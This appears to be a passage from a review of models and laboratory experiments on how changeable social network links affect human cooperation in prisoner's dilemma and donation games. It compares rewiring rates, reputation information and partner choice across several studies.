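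That calculation assumes that both kinds of mutant appear equally often and in the same places. *Public goods games on any population structure*, a study of games in larger groups, follows common practice by placing the first cooperator at a random position. Maciejewski and colleagues show that this can mislead on uneven networks if mutations are errors in copying. On a large star with summed payoffs and strong enough selection, a hub in a population of cooperators earns far more than the leaves, so a leaf that considers copying it almost always does. In a population of defectors, everyone earns nothing, so players copy only half the time. Copying errors therefore produce defectors among cooperators about twice as often as cooperators among defectors. A fair comparison must multiply each fixation probability by the rate at which that mutant appears. Rewired networks with large hubs could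 need the same correction.

Some papers use a weaker, relative standard. Sheng and colleagues say that a growing network promotes cooperation if a lone cooperator is more likely to take over on it than on the corresponding fixed network. In a population of 100, a rise in that probability from 0.002 to 0.006 would meet the standard, although both values are below the 0.01 that chance alone would give.

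## Experiments with people

Experiments with people can test how cooperation changes when links stay fixed, change at random or change as the players wish. They cannot test a particular copying rule, because people decide for themselves, whereas simulated players follow the rule the modeller gives them. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) compared all three conditions in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*.

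### Fixed, reshuffled and chosen links

Rand and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Jordan, Rand and colleagues later reanalysed the data and described the design in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013). Groups averaged 20 people. At the start, the computer created 20% of all possible links at random, which gave each player about four partners. In every round, each player either paid 50 points per partner to give each of them 100, or paid nothing. The same choice applied to all partners. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a session would last five rounds on average.

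This is a donation game with b/c = 2. Rand and colleagues varied what happened to the links between rounds:

- In the fixed condition, they never changed.
- In the random condition, the computer reshuffled the whole network every round.
- In the viscous condition, the computer picked 10% of all pairs of players. One member of each pair, chosen by chance, learned what the other had just done and could cut the link between them or, if there was none, create one.
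- The fluid condition worked the same way, with 30% of pairs.

Cooperation fell over time in the fixed, random and viscous conditions. It stayed high only in the fluid condition, where players tended to cut links to defectors and form links with cooperators, so cooperators gained more and better partners.

Cooperation declined under random reshuffling, which agrees with the prediction that very fast strategy-independent rewiring leads to defection. But it also declined on the fixed network, so the experiment shows that random change did not prevent the decline and gives little evidence about whether it did harm. The fixed network was a weak benchmark because players had about four partners each and b/c was only 2, well below what the rule b/c > k requires. According to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), most fixed-network experiments do not satisfy this rule, and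 later ones that did found stable cooperation. A fair test of whether random change hurts people's cooperation would have to start from a network that satisfies the rule.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, made a similar comparison on a square grid. They analysed the decisions of 400 people. In 15 groups, people kept the same neighbours, and in 10 groups they got new ones after each interaction. They concluded that people adjusted their behaviour consistently across the two treatments, and that this way of adjusting does not promote cooperation.

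### When players can drop a partner

In *Co-evolution of behavior and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011), 20 groups of ten people played for 30 rounds without being told how long the game would last. Each person had three partners and chose separately whether to cooperate with each one. The payoffs were T = €0.40, R = €0.25, P = 0 and S = −€0.10. In half of the groups, players could end a partnership after each round, and the computer then gave both people a new partner at random.

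Cooperation was significantly higher in these groups than in those with fixed links. *Self-organization & cooperative behaviour in dynamic social networks* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2010), an earlier poster on groups with changeable links, reports average cooperation of 59.7% in them. It also reports that the odds of a player cutting a link were about 32 times as high when the partner had defected (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.47). For example, someone who dropped 2% of cooperating partners would drop about 40% of defecting ones.

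That bias is far stronger than the fast-rewiring model of Wu and colleagues requires, where full cooperation is stable only if C-D links break more than T/R = 1.6 times as often as C-C links. But that condition doesn't apply to this experiment, because players who are often dropped end up with fewer links in the model, whereas here every abandoned defector got a new partner at once and always had three people to exploit. Being dropped hurt a defector only if the new partner was less willing to cooperate. In a group where nearly everyone cooperated, a defector could go from one partner to the next and lose little, which may partly explain why cooperation stayed near 60%.

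Cooperative players also formed triangles, in which two of a player's partners were also partners of each other. The starting network had no triangles, and players could see only their own partners in the network.

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave people much more control. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds with T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = −1, and everyone began with five partners. Depending on the condition, each player could make up to one, three or five changes every one, three or six rounds. For each change, players could either cut a link without the partner's consent or propose a link to a player they chose, who could refuse. Everyone could see all the other players' moves from the previous five rounds.

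When players could change links every round or every third round, cooperation started higher than on fixed networks and stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end. On fixed networks, cooperation declined throughout the game. When players could change links only once, halfway through the game, the effect on cooperation was small.

Wang and colleagues drew the 24 players for each of 94 games from only 108 people, so the average participant played about 21 times. They randomized the order of the conditions and adjusted for individual differences and experience. Still, people who have played together so often may have learned what to expect from one another, and newcomers might not reach the same levels of cooperation.

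### Why cooperators keep defecting partners

In the games of Wang and colleagues, cooperators rarely left defectors, although most strategy-dependent models assume that they do so when they can. Only 10% of all changes were deletions. When players could make changes every round, cooperators accepted roughly 40% of the links that defectors proposed to them and seldom cut them later.

Cooperators were still linked to one another more often than expected by chance, partly because they turned down defectors and partly because defectors seldom proposed links to them. A defector proposed a link to another defector with probability 0.24 and to a cooperator with probability 0.10.

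Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of deletions to the payoffs. A cooperator with one change to make could gain 4 points per round by adding a cooperator or save 1 point by dropping a defector. Defectors earned a point even from each other, so they had no reason to cut any link. Networks therefore became dense, in some cases complete. When a few players defected late in the game, cooperators responded by defecting too, and cooperation collapsed.

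To test this, Wang and colleagues lowered S to −5 and P to −1. A cooperator now lost more points by keeping a defecting partner than a new cooperating partner would add, and defectors lost points by playing each other. Deletions rose to 22% of changes. In seven of the nine games with changeable links, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. The value of a link matters here as it does in the fast-rewiring model, where a bonus for every encounter changed the threshold for cooperation.

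The limited number of changes can't be the whole explanation, though. The networks in the original game were nearly complete, so cooperators had hardly anyone left to add and gave up nothing of value by using a change to drop a defector. They still didn't do it.

In Rand and colleagues' game, a cooperator gains 50 points with a cooperating partner and loses 50 with a defecting one, so the game lies on the boundary between the two versions.

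### How fast links have to change

In experiments by Rand and colleagues, cooperation failed when 10% of pairs could change their link each round and survived at 30%. Others took this as support for the critical rewiring speed that several models predict. Wang and colleagues disagree because they found no threshold. In their experiments, one change every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly, and each further increase in speed raised it by less.

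Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, tested nine rewiring rates from 0% to 100%, with ten sessions at each. They used the same payoffs and way of picking pairs as Rand and colleagues. The 1,529 participants played only once, for 15 rounds, in groups that averaged 17 people. Cooperation began at about 65% at every rewiring rate. It held up best at the 70% rate and declined at lower and higher rates.

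Part of the disagreement arises because the papers measure speed in different units. What matters to a cooperator is how long it takes to get away from a particular defector. If the computer picks 10% of pairs each round and then picks which of the two decides, a player has a 5% chance per round of being able to leave a given partner, and so waits 20 rounds on average. The same calculation for the other conditions gives:

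| Experiment | Opportunities to change links | Wait to leave a given partner, in rounds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues | 10% of pairs each round | 20 | Fell |
| Rand and colleagues | 30% of pairs each round | 6.7 | Stayed high |
| Shirado and colleagues | 30% of pairs each round | 6.7 | Fell |
| Shirado and colleagues | 70% of pairs each round | 2.9 | Roughly steady |
| Shirado and colleagues | 100% of pairs each round | 2 | Fell |
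| Wang and colleagues | One change every three rounds | At most 3 | 80–100% until near the end |
| Wang and colleagues | Five changes every round | 1 | 80–100% until near the end |

In the viscous condition, the average wait was therefore four times as long as the average session, and the network was close to fixed. Players who could make only one change every three rounds were able to leave a defector much sooner, because they could use that change on anyone they chose. Wang and colleagues attribute their larger effects to this freedom of choice and to the requirement that both players agree to a new link.

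A 30% rewiring rate sustained cooperation in Rand and colleagues' sessions, which lasted five rounds on average, but not in Shirado and colleagues' sessions, which lasted 15. The difference in length may explain the different results, because a gradual decline in cooperation is easier to detect over more rounds.

Shirado and colleagues explain the peak at 70% by tracking how quickly links between cooperators and defectors formed and broke. When players could rarely change links, they took almost any partner, and cooperators accumulated defectors. As players gained partners, they became choosier. At rates between 70% and 90%, cooperators left defectors faster than defectors found new cooperators. At 100%, cooperators dropped many defectors in the first few rounds, but defectors kept coming back, and some cooperators gave up and defected. Some players defected throughout, whatever happened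 to their links.

Defectors could chase cooperators in this way only because nobody could refuse a new link. Shirado and colleagues acknowledge that the result might have been different if both sides had to agree. Wang and colleagues' modified game did require both to agree, and players who could change their links to all 23 others every round cooperated about as much as those limited to five changes. So the harm from very fast rewiring may depend on whether players can refuse links, and in most simulations they can't.

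### Seeing what a partner did

In the experiments with changeable links described so far, players knew something about how others had behaved. *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2015) varied how much they knew. The 243 participants played 25 rounds in groups of 17 to 25. The game was a weak prisoner's dilemma (T ≈ 1.43) in which a cooperator earned 7 points and a defector 10 for each cooperating partner. After each round, players could cut any links they had and propose up to five new ones, which the other person could reject.

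Depending on the session, players saw each group member's last 0, 1, 3 or 5 actions. When they saw no past actions, they knew how many of their partners had cooperated but not which ones, and cooperation declined rapidly. Cooperation lasted only when players could see past actions.

Of the sessions in which people chose their own links, those without information come closest to strategy-independent rewiring. Players could cut links as often as they liked, but a cooperator who wanted to drop a defector had to guess who it was. Links to cooperators and to defectors were therefore about equally likely to be cut, which in the fast-rewiring model leaves the original dilemma unchanged. The match is only approximate, because players with many defecting partners may have cut more links than others.

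When players had a longer record of one another's past actions, cooperators were linked to one another more often and their links lasted longer. Players judged one another by a weighted average of the share of past rounds in which a person had cooperated and that person's most recent action.

Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, seem to contradict this. From an experiment with 2,675 participants, they conclude that reputation matters for choosing partners, but that only the ability to change links drives the level of cooperation. Players could pay 50 units to give a partner 100, had four partners on average at the start, and played 16 rounds. When everyone could cut and propose links each round, cooperation approached 100% within two or three rounds, whether or not players saw information about the reputation of possible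 new partners.

In *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) reply that the condition "without reputation" did include reputation. Its players knew nothing about strangers, but they saw each current partner's last move, both when they chose how to play and when they decided whom to drop. In the earlier experiment, people with only that information used it to cut ties with defectors.

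The objection is sound, and the two sets of results agree once it is taken into account. For rewiring to raise cooperation, people need to know which of their current partners defected, but not anything about the strangers who replace them. Longer records do not clearly raise cooperation further. Most models in which players inherit or learn a rewiring rule make the same assumption about what players know. The information may also need to be free, since *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that costly information can hurt cooperation in dynamic networks.

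Melamed and colleagues also found that higher initial clustering, where a player's partners are more often linked to each other, predicted more cooperation when links were fixed but made no difference when players could change them.

Moving away from defectors is less useful if players can't take their good partners with them. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could change neighbours by moving around a partly empty grid, but this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Groups of cooperators formed, then dissolved within a few rounds because cooperators at the edges grew tired of being exploited.

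### Cooperating to attract partners

Strategy-dependent rewiring helps cooperators in most models because it changes whom they meet. With people, it also gives defectors a reason to start cooperating.

Jordan and colleagues found that players who had defected in the previous round were more likely to switch to cooperation if more of their partners had cooperated. This held in the fixed, viscous and fluid conditions. Compared with having no cooperating partners, having only cooperating partners multiplied the odds of switching by about 2.2 on fixed networks and 4.4 on fluid ones.

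Jordan and colleagues conclude that on fluid networks defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did. The averages over all rounds do not support this by themselves. Jordan and colleagues had predicted this behaviour only for the early rounds, when many new links form. They expected players to respond more to their neighbours once the network settled, which it did by about round 5. Defection spread between neighbours in all three conditions, which they suggest is because cooperators retaliate even at a cost to themselves.

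Their explanation for the defectors is that even someone surrounded by defectors can benefit from cooperating, because it attracts new partners. Biely and colleagues' rational players cooperate for the same reason. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* likewise attributes the benefit of changeable links mainly to defectors who try cooperating to attract partners, and less to cooperators who persist among defectors. The collapse at the end of Wang and colleagues' games fits this account too, since attracting partners is of little use when the game is about to end.

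In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) classified participants as egoistic or prosocial and then placed them in networks of one type or in networks with equal numbers of both. They conclude that a prosocial orientation changes how networks develop and fosters cooperation. Strategic cooperation is therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect of rewiring on cooperation, because if people cooperated only to win partners, selfish players should do so as readily as generous ones.

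### People do not copy the best earner

Several experiments thus match the models' finding that cooperation does better when people can leave defectors, but people make decisions differently from the players in the models. Cuesta and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, report that people do not base their decisions on payoffs. They cooperate if enough of their partners did so in the last round, and more readily if they did so themselves. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, participants did not see what their neighbours earned.

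Much of the theory, including the role of hubs, depends on copying successful players. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) suggests that fixed networks may help real players less than simulated ones because real players tend to cooperate conditionally, regardless of payoffs. Other possible reasons it lists are low benefit-to-cost ratios and the number and position of the initial cooperators.

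The experiments also differed in scale, with 10 to about 25 people per group and at most 30 rounds, while many simulations use a thousand or more players and run far longer. In the sessions of Shirado and colleagues, players ended up with 60% to 70% of all possible links, or about 10 partners out of 16. A group that dense has little room for hubs or separate clusters. The density also makes the cooperation that survived more impressive, since b/c was 2 and the rule for fixed networks would require a ratio of about 10.

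*Statistical physics of human cooperation* warns that when an experiment reproduces a model's incentives, participants may also behave as predicted because they have worked out what earns the most, which doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in daily life. Behaviour that helps in everyday life but brings no gain in the laboratory would be stronger evidence. The experiment of Cuesta and colleagues may provide some. The vast majority of participants cut links to defectors, although a defecting partner didn't reduce their payoffs, because S and P were both zero. However, some may have done so to put pressure on others to cooperate, which could have raised their own later payoffs.

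None of these experiments tested the two strategy-independent rules that favour cooperation in theory. None alternated between sparse and dense versions of the same communities, as in the model of Su and colleagues. Random reshuffling did not test the adoption-triggered rule either, because it happens regardless of strategy adoption.

An experimenter could easily have the computer cut a player's links after each switch and add random ones at long intervals. It would be harder to identify the copied player, whose link must be kept, because a person who begins to cooperate is not necessarily copying anyone. If Jordan and colleagues are right, some people begin to cooperate when all their partners are defecting. Such a player has no cooperating partner to stay linked to, and keeping that link is how the rule helps cooperation.
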